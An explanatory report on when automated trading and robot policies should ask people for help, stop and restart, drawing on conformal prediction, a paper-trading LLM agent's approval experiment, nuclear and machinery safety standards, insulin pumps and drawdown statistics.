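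4. If the set has exactly one member, take that action. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose the trading firm accepts a failure rate of 10 per cent and has 19 past situations that its traders have labelled with the right action. The position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.75, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 25 per cent.

| Situation | Buy | Wait | Sell | Set | Result |
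|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dip on a quiet day | 80% | 15% | 5% | Buy | The policy buys |
| Dip before an interest-rate decision | 50% | 40% | 10% | Buy, wait | The policy asks |
| Forced selling | 97% | 2% | 1% | Buy | The policy buys, wrongly |

The guarantee comes from counting places in a ranking. If the new situation arises in the same way as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right action whenever the new score is in one of the lowest 18 places, which has a chance of 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. If the person always picks the right action when the set contains it, the policy and the person together are right at least 90 per cent of the time.

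This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the sets then get larger and the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues set a target of 85 per cent correct plans for a robot in an office kitchen. Its plans were correct 62 per cent of the time without help and 87 per cent when it could ask for help, which it did on 67 per cent of tasks. A simpler way of building the sets needed help on 81 per cent of tasks to do as well. With GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, 87 per cent of plans were still correct, but the model needed help in 86 per cent of cases.

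The kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the model has an accurate description of the surrounding objects, and that the person gives the right answer.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption about execution. Their system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes each in words, and adds the option "none of the above." It then narrows the options, acting if only one movement remains and asking a question if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and the policy learns from the correction. This distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the robot cannot do, and answering aloud takes a person much less effort than intervening physically.

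### Why the guarantee can lapse in rare conditions

In the third row of the trading example, the policy buys during forced selling without asking anyone. This does not break the guarantee, which limits only the average failure rate over all situations. A failure rate of 10 per cent allows 200 failures in 2,000 days, and forced selling occurs on only one of those days, so the policy could fail every time it occurs and still meet its target.

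The firm could ask for a separate 90 per cent guarantee on days of forced selling, but the formula needs at least nine examples of such days. With fewer, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the set includes every action and every decision goes to a person. That would be sensible during forced selling if the firm could tell when it was happening.

The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the old situations and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Exchangeability no longer holds if the market changes after calibration. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes both limits of KnowNo's guarantee.

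Two recent experiments tested what happens when conditions change. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A network controlled the arm by turning images and instructions directly into movements. They set the conformal threshold to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps at which the robot needed help. On familiar tasks, one version caught 82 per cent of those steps, but only about a third of its requests were necessary, and its overall accuracy was 48 per cent, close to chance.

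When the team moved the objects or added new ones, the guarantee no longer applied. The conformal method still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it again raised many false alarms. Its accuracy was already poor on familiar tasks, so the changed conditions cannot be the main reason. A small network trained on an expert's step-by-step labels reached 89 per cent accuracy on familiar tasks while catching 78 per cent of the steps that needed help. The network has no guarantee, and it also did worse when the objects changed.

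Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied agents that follow written directions through buildings. Treating each step as a separate example did not work, because one wrong turn affects every later step. One agent's sets of possible moves contained the right move at only 85 per cent of steps, against a target of 90 per cent. Their method instead gives each complete route a single score, taken from its worst step. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes whose sets contained the right move at every step was, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings the agents had never seen, that share fell short of the target in five of six combinations of agent and dataset.

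They also ran simulations in unseen buildings, where the agent asked for help when its set had more than a certain number of moves.

| The agent asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper was a program that knew the map and the goal and never made a mistake, so a person would probably achieve less. Each answer also changes the rest of the route, and Feliren and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover routes where the agent received help. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem. When agents update their safety margins, their behavior changes, so errors measured before the update may no longer predict later ones.

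One remedy is to make the sets larger. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version whose guarantee holds as long as the new conditions differ from the old by no more than a fixed amount. The firm would have to decide in advance how different a crisis could be, and larger sets would mean more questions on ordinary days.

### AllPath: a trading agent with and without approval

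Little evidence exists about how human approval works in a trading system that runs for weeks, but AllPath provides some. Tian Zhang has run this trading agent since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live market prices but pretend money. Ordinary code checks prices against each strategy's rules every 15 to 60 minutes. At night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies.

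Code checks every proposal before it takes effect. The strategy file must not have changed since the model read it, and the version number must go up. The proposal may alter only a strategy's reasoning and trading rules, so the model cannot take a strategy out of monitoring or give itself permission to trade without approval.

From 11 to 27 August, every proposal from the nightly review also needed Zhang's approval. From then until 2 October, proposals took effect automatically if they passed the code checks.

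| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two and a half weeks | Five weeks |
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by Zhang beforehand | 2 | Not applicable |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median of 8.8 hours | Within about two minutes |

A second account, which mirrored Zhang's real holdings without placing orders, produced 24 of the 56 automatic changes. Excluding that account, the rate on the paper account still rose from about 2.5 proposals a week to about 6. The market also changed between the two periods, so ending approval may not have caused the rise.

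Both of Zhang's vetoes concerned chip stocks, TSMC and Nvidia. Prices had risen, leaving the agent's orders to buy after a dip too far below the market to execute. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price and, in one case, also raising the limits on position size. Zhang refused, believing that chip stocks move in cycles and that the right response was to wait for prices to fall.

No code check would have blocked these proposals, because they broke no rule and their reasoning was consistent. The vetoes show that a person can add a view of the market that the system lacks. The paper reports no returns, so it does not establish whether that view was correct. Zhang also recorded the reason from memory on 12 September, about two weeks after the second veto.

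One of the four approved proposals corrected a units error in the Nvidia strategy's position limit. The rule expressed the limit as a percentage (12), but the system measured positions as decimals (0.12). Every position was smaller than 12, so the limit never applied. The nightly review found the error, and Zhang approved the correction.

The time to a decision ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, and the longest wait spanned a weekend. A wait of 8.8 hours may be acceptable for changing a strategy, but it would be useless in the invented incident, where the loss grew from $3 million to $10 million in 35 minutes. Even a short wait can hurt an individual order. According to the agent's notes, AllPath orders that needed approval were delayed by roughly 20 to 120 minutes. In one case, a rule called for selling shares above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038.

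During the five weeks without approval, the agent added 19 trading rules. Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night. A removal does not prove that a rule was bad, because Zhang may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. Zhang concludes that human review still happened, but later. With real money, the account would have been exposed to those rules for about a week before anyone removed them. A large enough fall in the account would have restored the approval requirement until Zhang reset it, but no such fall occurred. The fourth view favours this kind of latched stop.

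The comparison cannot show which arrangement is safer. The only operator was the paper's first author, who had no money at stake in the paper-trading account and made just six decisions in the first period. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets. Zhang claims only that these events happened and that the person and the code caught different kinds of problems.

The incidents are stronger evidence for the third view than the vetoes, because something was clearly wrong. All four of AllPath's live strategies had the status "draft," but the monitoring code covered only strategies marked "active," so for days none had a working stop-loss, although every page displayed them as normal. No check covered this case, and Zhang found it by hand. Later, the broker's system sent replies without order numbers, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. This used up five one-time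 rules on trades that never took place. Zhang noticed it while reading the journal.

A screen can also mislead the person who relies on it. AllPath displayed the time it had submitted an order as the time of the trade, and Zhang misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

Zhang's repairs were mostly new fixed rules and clearer displays. Every page now shows a "not monitored" label for any strategy the code does not monitor, and AllPath treats a reply without an order number as an error. A person had to discover each of these problems, but code can now detect a missing order number automatically.

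## The fourth view: stop automatically, restart by human decision

In the fourth view, a program stops the policy without human approval, and the policy stays off until a person decides to restart it. This generalises AllPath's rule for a large fall in the account, which code could trigger but only Zhang could lift.

The fourth view automates the stop but not the restart because a late stop costs far more than a late restart. In the invented incident, the loss grew from $3 million to $10 million in 35 minutes, or about $200,000 a minute. Once the account holds only cash, a delay costs at most the profit the policy would have made, which averages $44,250 a day with containment. Waiting a full day to restart therefore costs about as much as stopping 13 seconds late.

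A program's mistaken stop is also easier to correct than a mistaken restart by the head of risk. The head of risk can usually switch a healthy policy back on the next morning, but restarting a faulty one can lose the firm another $12 million, with no way to undo the loss.

Staff also make a better restart decision when they have time. After the stop, they can read the logs, call other firms and replay the morning's prices through the policy with no money at stake. Knight's engineers didn't have that time because their system was still trading.

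The argument is weaker when the safe state is safe only for a short time. An account can be left in cash for weeks, but a driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks the road until someone moves it, and a diabetic whose pump stops delivering insulin can become dangerously ill within hours.

### Latched stops in engineering standards

Nuclear engineers have long used latched stops. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when a measurement, such as the water level in a steam generator, goes out of range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges these systems against a 1991 standard from the engineering association IEEE. Clause 5.2, as restated in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors*, requires a protective action to finish once it has begun. After that, "deliberate operator action shall be required to return the safety systems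 to normal."

The evaluation concerns a digital protection system called HIPS, which follows the clause by separating measurement from action. The part that monitors the reactor may reset, but a separate circuit keeps each valve or breaker in its safe position until an operator releases it. This circuit consists of transistors and logic gates simple enough for technicians to test periodically. Ordinary control signals can move the equipment only when an operator has enabled them with a switch and no safety command is active. If a learned policy ran the plant, its commands would be ordinary control signals.

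The requirement to finish the action would matter to the trading firm too. Suppose the index bounces at 11:15, when the fallback controller has sold half of what remained, and the loss drops back below $10 million. A rule like clause 5.2 would require the controller to keep selling. If it stopped, the firm would be left with part of a losing position and no policy to manage it.

US regulations require new reactor designs to meet the standard. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to check the circuit diagrams for "seal-in" features, which keep a protective action going after the signal that started it ends.

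Under the European Union's machinery regulation, once someone presses an emergency stop, the stop command stays in force until a person releases the device. Releasing it "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting," so a worker then has to start the machine with a separate control.

The extra step helps because the person who releases the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine. Operators must be able to check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away before it starts. The regulation also prohibits unexpected starts when power or a network connection returns. An equivalent rule for trading would prohibit a program from resuming by itself after a server reboots.

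The regulation doesn't require a person for every restart. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after an ordinary stop if this creates no hazard. For example, a packing machine might pause when it runs out of boxes and continue when more arrive.

### The evidence needed for a restart

A human decision to restart gives little protection if nobody knows what went wrong. The NRC learned this from two failures at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Companies sometimes have to stop a service again after restarting it, as Waymo has with freeway driving.

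On 22 February 1983, during the start-up of Salem's Unit 1, the protection system sent an automatic shutdown signal, but both circuit breakers that should have carried out the shutdown failed to open. According to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not realise the breakers had failed. Three days later, during another start-up, both breakers failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds after the automatic signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to improper maintenance, which caused excessive wear in the relays that open the breakers.

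In July 1983 the NRC wrote to reactor operators across the country. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) called for programmes to ensure that the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of the safety equipment, are "fully understood prior to plant restart." The NRC then collected the best features of the operators' replies into guidelines, which appear in NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*. A plant may restart after a review team has established that:

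1. The team knows the root cause and the sequence of events.
2. Staff have corrected the cause, at least for the near term.
3. The main safety systems responded within their specified limits.
4. The review has uncovered no new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs far more often than expected.

Two people must agree to the restart: a manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and an engineer trained in how reactors behave during such events. If either refuses, or the event fails any of the four tests, a separate committee reviews it. Staff must also preserve the physical evidence.

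The third test would probably have exposed Salem's fault on 22 February, because the team would have had to check whether the breakers opened on the automatic signal. The trading firm should likewise examine both the stop and the policy. It would find that closing out took 20 minutes and cost $2 million beyond the limit, which might be a reason to start selling earlier next time.

After a significant event or serious performance problems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can place a shut-down plant under a special oversight process. The NRC then approves a restart checklist, and the plant cannot run again until the NRC authorises it.

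### When does a blind restart pay?

Whether such caution makes sense elsewhere depends on what it costs. Suppose the fault behind a stop is still present with probability q, and restarting with it causes harm H. Restarting without an inspection then causes an average harm of qH. Inspecting first costs C, the profit lost while the system is off. If the inspection always finds the fault, skipping it is better only when q is below C/H.

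If H is $10 million and a two-hour inspection costs $20,000 an hour, C is $40,000 and the threshold is 0.4 per cent. The firm should skip the inspection only if fewer than one restart in 250 would repeat the harm.

| Situation | Harm from a bad restart (H) | Cost of inspecting first (C) | A blind restart pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $10 million | $40,000 (2 hours at $20,000) | 0.4% |
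| The invented firm, inspecting for one day | $12 million | $44,250 | 0.37% |
| Expensive downtime | $10 million | $2 million (2 hours at $1 million) | 20% |
| Slow inspection | $10 million | $2.4 million (120 hours at $20,000) | 24% |
| Small possible harm | $100,000 | $40,000 | 40% |
| One failed online payment | $50 | $5,000 (half an hour of lost sales) | Any value |

Automatic restart is the better choice when downtime is expensive, when a repeat does little harm, or when most stops are false, which makes q small. In the last row it is better even if the fault is certainly present, because trying again costs less than waiting for an engineer.

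The firm's own q is hard to estimate because another disaster requires both a faulty policy and a rare condition. The policy will certainly still buy during crashes, but the forced selling may be over. If days of forced selling were independent of one another, the chance of another one tomorrow would be 0.05 per cent, and the firm could restart immediately. But large funds may need several days to finish selling. If that raises the chance to 2 per cent, restarting without an inspection costs $240,000 on average, more than five times the cost of a day's inspection.

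Inspections also miss faults. If the inspection in the base case found only half of them, it would be worth half as much and the threshold would double to 0.8 per cent.

If the system also restarts automatically after every later stop, and each restart independently has the same chance q of causing the harm again, the expected total harm from restarts is qH/(1 − q). With q = 10 per cent, this is $1.1 million, slightly more than the $1 million for a single restart. With q = 90 per cent, it is $90 million instead of $9 million. Allowing at most three automatic restarts would reduce the $90 million to about $24 million.

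### The case for automatic resumption

Stock exchanges routinely restart trading without waiting for a diagnosis. When a share's price moves too far too fast, many exchanges halt trading in it for a fixed period, often five minutes, and then reopen it with an auction. During the halt, the exchange collects traders' orders without executing them. It then calculates the price at which the most shares can change hands. If buyers and sellers would trade 8,000 shares at $47 and fewer at any other price, the share reopens at $47.

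The auction takes the place of an inspection, because it shows whether buyers have returned before continuous trading resumes. An official would have trouble doing better, since the price may have fallen for thousands of separate reasons and any choice of when to reopen would help either the buyers or the sellers. A long halt also prevents people who did nothing wrong from trading, and halts have sometimes worsened a fall. However, a halt pauses a whole market, and a firm with a faulty policy can keep that policy switched off after the exchange reopens.

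Software engineers use a similar method, also called a circuit breaker, when one program depends on another. Suppose an online shop sends payments to a separate payment service. After five failures in a row, the breaker opens and rejects further payments immediately, so repeated attempts don't overload the service. Thirty seconds later, it lets through a few trial payments. If they succeed, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker waits another thirty seconds and tries again.

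This works because a trial does little harm and its result is clear within seconds. It would not have helped Knight, because the market executed Knight's unwanted orders normally. A breaker that looked only for failed orders would have counted every trial as a success.

Insulin pumps provide the best evidence for automatic resumption. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin makes it fall too low, and several hours of low glucose can cause seizures. A pump connected to a glucose sensor can suspend insulin delivery when glucose falls to a set level. A predictive pump suspends delivery earlier, when a program forecasts that glucose will soon reach that level.

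Both kinds of pump resume by themselves because the user may be unable to restart them. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* points out that a person with low glucose may be unconscious and unable to respond to an alarm.

The pumps use different rules for resuming. Some suspend insulin for up to two hours if the user ignores the alarm, then resume at the programmed rate, as *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes. The Basal-IQ system can resume as soon as glucose starts to rise, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*. A timer limits the harm from withholding insulin but does not show that the danger has passed, whereas rising glucose is evidence that it is passing. Suspensions are often short. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, a study of ten people, found that 52 automatic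 suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average and that none coincided with low glucose.

*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review from 2023, found 11 studies of these pumps, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten were randomised trials. Seven of those assigned people to separate groups, and three gave each participant both treatments in turn. The trials had between 55 and 247 participants and lasted from two weeks to 12 months. Device makers funded five of them and gave in-kind support to three more.

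ASPIRE In-Home, a three-month trial of 247 people, compared pumps that suspended insulin at a set glucose level with sensor-equipped pumps that did not. Episodes of low glucose at night were about 32 per cent less frequent with automatic suspension, and long-term average glucose was no worse. But *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a slight increase in high glucose across the trials of this type of pump. To judge whether a pump resumes safely, researchers measure glucose when it restarts and again two and four hours later.

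These trials show that stopping and resuming automatically is better than not stopping at all. They do not compare automatic resumption with resumption by a person, since no group had to restart its pumps after every suspension. But a rule that required a sleeping patient to restart the pump seems unlikely to be safe.

The pump's trigger measures the danger itself, low glucose, so the danger has passed once glucose recovers. The trading firm's trigger measures losses that have already happened, and once the account holds only cash, that figure can't show whether a restart is safe. The firm's map therefore lifts the restriction at $5 million automatically but requires a person to decide whether to restart after a close-out.

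### What a restart rule should specify

The firm's map gives the condition for resuming after a close-out in one line: the head of risk agrees in writing, after a review of the cause. That leaves a lot to decide under pressure. A fuller rule, borrowing from the NRC's guidelines, could look like this:

| Question | Rule after a close-out |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The head of risk and an engineer from outside the trading desk must both agree; a committee settles disagreements |
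| On what evidence? | A timeline of the loss, its cause, the correction, and a check that the stop itself worked |
| At what level? | One-tenth of normal positions, with the loss limits cut in proportion |
| After how long? | No earlier than the next trading day, then five days without a trigger before any increase |
| What if a trigger fires again? | The policy stops, and the procedure starts over |
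| What is the overall limit? | The firm retires the policy if losses since the first purchase reach $20 million |

The overall limit is necessary because each restart resets the loss count to zero. Without it, three restarts that each ended at a $10 million limit would cost another $30 million and break no rule.

Starting at one-tenth of normal size is useful as a test. It does not change the break-even probability, because it reduces the profit and the possible harm in the same proportion. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a software fault remains, and the fault would appear on half of all trading days. After five clean days, that chance falls to about 0.8 per cent. If the fault appears in those five days, it costs $1.2 million at the reduced size instead of $12 million. The smaller positions therefore lower the expected loss from about $2.3 million to $230,000, but give up about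 $200,000 of profit.

A staged restart is almost useless for detecting a fault that appears only in rare conditions. If the fault appears only during forced selling, on one day in 2,000, five days without a failure barely change the 20 per cent chance that it remains. The firm would need to trade at reduced size for years to learn much, so it has to rely on finding and correcting the cause.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a detailed protocol for the period between an AI agent's stop and a human decision. It is one person's draft, and the IETF, the internet's main standards body, has not endorsed it. When certain triggers fire, a controlling program outside the agent blocks every action that would change anything, but the agent may still read records and plan. The program then contacts designated people in order, trying the next if it cannot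 reach one.

The person can approve the action, approve it with constraints, order a different action, end the session, or ask once for more time. An action that the system's other rules prohibit stays blocked even if the person approves it. At the trading firm, this would prevent the head of risk from accidentally restarting the policy with positions above its limits.

Sato also allows constraints to expire after a set time. This could be a problem for a staged restart, because the agent's limits might widen without anyone checking its performance. The rules on written reasons also seem backwards, since a person must give reasons to end a session but not to approve an action. By the argument from asymmetry, the decision to let the agent continue needs written reasons more, because it is the one that can repeat the harm.

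### A recorded restart after 66 minutes

The token-buying agent in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* stopped and was later restarted in May 2026. It followed simple, fixed rules rather than a learned policy, and it bought the token to support the token's price in a small trading pool. Its stop-loss was set to pause the agent if the price fell 30 per cent within ten minutes.

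Early on 7 May, a single sale cut the price by 46 per cent and drained about $1,666 from the pool. The stop-loss paused the agent at 02:38 UTC. Sixty-six minutes later, a person recorded an approval in the public thread used earlier to authorise the agent's launch, and buying resumed. The agent had spent 1.46 SOL that day, and its daily cap was still 5 SOL.

The paper does not report what anyone checked in those 66 minutes, such as who had sold or whether more sales were likely. The approval did not lower the daily cap, and the paper describes no trial period.

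The new baseline made the safeguard weaker in one respect. The stop-loss now measured from a price that had already fallen 46 per cent, so the token could suddenly fall 30 per cent from there, to 62 per cent below its earlier price, before the agent paused again. A slow decline might not trigger the stop at all. Before the experiment began, the token had lost about 61 per cent over 24 hours, which is less than 1 per cent every ten minutes if spread evenly.

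The quick decision may still have been reasonable under the restart model, because the agent could spend at most another 3.54 SOL that day. The same procedure would be much harder to defend for a $100 million account.

The paper also warns that someone who gained control of the agent's computer could fabricate approval records. Sato's protocol would require approvers to sign each decision digitally, which would make forgery harder if they keep their signing keys on a different machine.

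## Can a loss limit tell a failing policy from bad luck?

When the trading firm's policy loses $10 million, the stop-out rule switches it off, and the head of risk has to judge whether the policy failed or was unlucky. Hedge funds have the same problem with portfolio managers. In *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado ask at what loss a fund should stop out a manager, and how long a recovery it should accept. They start from how much a good manager can lose by chance.

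### The triple penance rule

Suppose a policy has an *edge*, meaning that it earns a positive average return of μ a year. Its yearly results vary around that average with standard deviation σ, and its daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve. After t years, its total return averages μt and has a standard deviation of σ√t. In the unluckiest 5 per cent of cases, the total is at least z = 1.645 standard deviations below average, so the policy has lost at least

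zσ√t − μt

This loss, zσ√t − μt, grows at first because √t rises faster than t when t is small, then shrinks as the steady gain catches up. It is largest when its rate of change, zσ/(2√t) − μ, is zero. This happens at t* = z²σ²/(4μ²), when the loss is z²σ²/(4μ). The loss returns to zero when zσ√t = μt, at t = z²σ²/μ² = 4t*. Recovering therefore takes three times as long as falling, whatever the values of μ, σ and z. Bailey and López de Prado call this the triple penance rule. *A set of functions for Triple Penance Rule*, a program based on their work, uses the same formulas.

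For example, a policy might have an average return μ and a standard deviation σ of 10 per cent a year each. If cash earns nothing, its *Sharpe ratio* (the average return above what cash earns, divided by the standard deviation) is 1. The loss it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding at a given time peaks at 6.8 per cent after about 8 months and returns to zero after 2.7 years. A firm willing to stop 5 per cent of its sound policies by mistake might therefore set its limit at 6.8 per cent.

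### Why a 5 per cent limit stops 26 per cent of sound policies

That firm would stop far more than 5 per cent of its sound policies. The 5 per cent is the chance that a sound policy is below the limit on one particular date, eight months in, but the limit applies every day. A policy that reaches the limit in March is stopped, even if it would have recovered by June.

In the continuous version of the model (Brownian motion with drift), the chance that a sound policy ever falls below its starting value by an amount *a* is exp(−2μa/σ²). *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (Landriault, Li and Zhang, 2014) gives the general formula. For a limit of a = z²σ²/(4μ), the chance is exp(−z²/2), or about 26 per cent. (Checking only at the end of each day lowers it to about 24 per cent.) In the first eight months, 18 per cent of sound policies touch the limit. To reduce the lifetime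 chance to 5 per cent, the firm would need a limit of σ² × ln 20/(2μ), or 15 per cent.

Many firms measure losses from the account's highest value instead of its starting value, as the invented firm does. Every policy eventually hits such a limit, however good it is, because each new peak gives it another chance to fall. Landriault and colleagues prove this and also calculate the average wait:

σ²/(2μ²) × (e^x − 1 − x), where x = 2μa/σ²

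For the 6.8 per cent limit, that is 0.76 years, or about nine months.

Simulations agree with both results. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated thousands of track records for policies with known Sharpe ratios. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the median policy's largest fall from a peak within one year was 0.77 times its annual standard deviation. That is 7.7 per cent in the example, so more than half of sound policies would break the 6.8 per cent limit within a year. One policy in ten fell more than 1.12 annual standard deviations below its starting value at some point in five years, close to the 1.15 that the formula gives with no time limit.

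A firm therefore has to know which error rate it is controlling. The survey *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common ones: the average time between false alarms, the chance of a false alarm before a set date, and the chance of ever having one. The table gives all three for the 6.8 per cent limit and compares a sound policy with two that have failed.

| Policy's true average return | Chance of losing 6.8% from the start within a year | Chance of ever doing so | Average time until a 6.8% fall from a peak |
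|---|---|---|---|
| +10% a year | 21% | 26% | 9 months |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 5.5 months |
| −10% a year | 81% | 100% | 3.7 months |

Failed policies hit the limit sooner than sound ones, but the difference is too small to make a stop strong evidence of failure. Suppose that one policy in ten has lost its edge completely and the others still earn 10 per cent a year. If the fixed limit stops a policy in its first year, the chance that it has no edge rises from 10 per cent to 21 per cent, so nearly four out of five such stops halt a sound policy.

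Raising the limit to 15 per cent makes a stop more informative, since 41 per cent of the policies it stops in the first year have no edge. But the higher limit stops only 13 per cent of the policies without an edge in that year, compared with 50 per cent under the lower limit.

### Runs of losses, and an edge nobody knows exactly

Real returns are often *serially correlated* rather than independent, so a bad month makes another bad month more likely and losses come in runs. In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each month's deviation from the average carries over to the next month. Over long periods, this carryover multiplies the variance of the total return by about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), and the largest loss at the 5 per cent level grows in the same proportion. If φ is 0.2, the factor is 1.5 and the limit in the example should be about 10 per cent. A firm that kept the limit at 6.8 per cent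 would eventually stop about 41 per cent of its sound policies.

Bailey and López de Prado conclude that ignoring serial correlation can understate the possible losses of hedge-fund strategies by up to 70 per cent. They estimate that some funds may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they are willing to accept. CAIA, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports that in monthly hedge-fund indices from 1990 to the start of 2013, recovery could take as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall, instead of three times. The wait may be no shorter, though, because serial correlation also lengthens the fall. In the example with φ = 0.2, the fall lasts about a year and the recovery about three years, compared with eight months and two years without serial correlation.

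The bell curve is also a poor fit for a policy that usually makes small gains and occasionally loses heavily. Landolfi simulated such policies with the same Sharpe ratio and standard deviation as the bell-curve model. Over three years, their median largest fall from a peak was 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 in the bell-curve model, but the worst tenth fell by at least 2.48, compared with 1.88. A firm that set its loss limit from a few quiet years would probably set it too low for a sound policy of this kind.

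The firm also doesn't know the policy's true edge. Landolfi estimates that a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the one-in-ten worst loss, measured from the starting value, by 48 per cent, which is more than any of the return patterns in that comparison raises it.

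In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) of the investment firm Capital Fund Management argue that managers and investors underestimate how long and deep normal drawdowns (falls from the account's highest value) can be. A policy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a ten-year record has a 5 per cent chance of being in a drawdown that has already lasted seven years or more.

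They acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish bad luck from an initial estimate of the Sharpe ratio that was too high, and use it instead to revise the estimate. At the 5 per cent level, the test's drawdown limit is about 1.5 standard deviations divided by the Sharpe ratio. If a policy with a standard deviation of 10 per cent is down 20 per cent, or two standard deviations, the highest Sharpe ratio that passes the test is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A manager who had assumed a ratio of 1 could lower the estimate to 0.75 and trade smaller without deciding whether the policy is broken.

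### When stopping raises the average return

A stop might still be worthwhile if it usually takes the firm out before further losses, even if nobody can say why the policy is losing. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when this happens. Their rule has two thresholds:

1. If the policy's total return over the last J periods falls below −γ, move all the money into a safe asset.
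2. When the policy's return in a single period is at least δ, move all of it back.

While the policy is off, the firm has to keep calculating what the policy would have earned. Unlike a latched stop, this rule restarts the policy without human approval.

Kaminski and Lo define the *stopping premium* as the change in average return that the rule causes. It equals the share of time spent out of the policy, multiplied by the safe asset's return minus what the policy would have averaged during that time. If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future returns, so the policy would have earned its usual average. Suppose that average is 8 per cent, cash pays 3 per cent, and the rule keeps the firm out 20 per cent of the time. The rule then lowers the average return by 0.2 × (8 − 3), or 1 percentage point a year. If the policy earns more than cash on average, no choice of thresholds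 can make the premium positive in a random walk.

If losses tend to continue, the premium is positive for reasonable thresholds when the serial correlation is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio over the same period. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.29 a month, so a monthly serial correlation of 0.2 would not guarantee a gain. If losses tend to reverse, the rule does worse than in a random walk because it sells before the recovery. This is a problem for the invented firm, whose policy buys falling markets because they usually bounce back.

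A stop can also raise returns when the market switches between a good state and a bad one. Kaminski and Lo estimated that US shares returned an average of 22.3 per cent a year in the good state and −39 per cent in the bad one. With cash earning 3 per cent, stopping raises the average return if more than (22.3 − 3)/(22.3 + 39), or about 31 per cent, of the time spent in cash falls in the bad state. The stop can therefore help even if most of that time falls in the good state, because shares lose more in the bad state than they gain in the good one.

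They tested the rule on daily prices of S&P 500 futures from January 1993 to November 2011, with ten-year US Treasury futures as the safe asset. They varied the period from one day to about a quarter, the exit threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, and the re-entry threshold from −0.5 to 1. Rules with short periods lowered the average return in most of these settings. Rules with periods longer than a month did better, and some raised it. In one monthly version, the return rose by 1.5 percentage points a year, volatility fell by 5 points, and the Sharpe ratio rose by as much as 20 per cent. The exit threshold affected the results more than the re-entry threshold.

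This gives limited support for stop-losses, because the 1.5-point gain comes from one of many settings, the analysis leaves out trading costs, and the underlying strategy was just to hold shares. In *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, Varma summarises a later test on nearly three decades of data from dozens of exchange-traded funds and concludes that mechanical drawdown rules rarely work.

### Cumulative sums and the price of fewer false stops

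Statisticians have a method designed specifically to detect a change, the *cumulative-sum rule*, or CUSUM. To check whether a policy has lost its edge, a monitor compares how probable each day's result would be without the edge (p₁) and with it (p₀). *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) writes out the calculation, which in plain notation is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(p₁/p₀))

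An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. If returns follow a bell curve and the policy's average daily return drops from μ to zero, the total rises on every day the policy earns less than μ/2. The total never goes below zero, so years of good results can't offset a recent decline.

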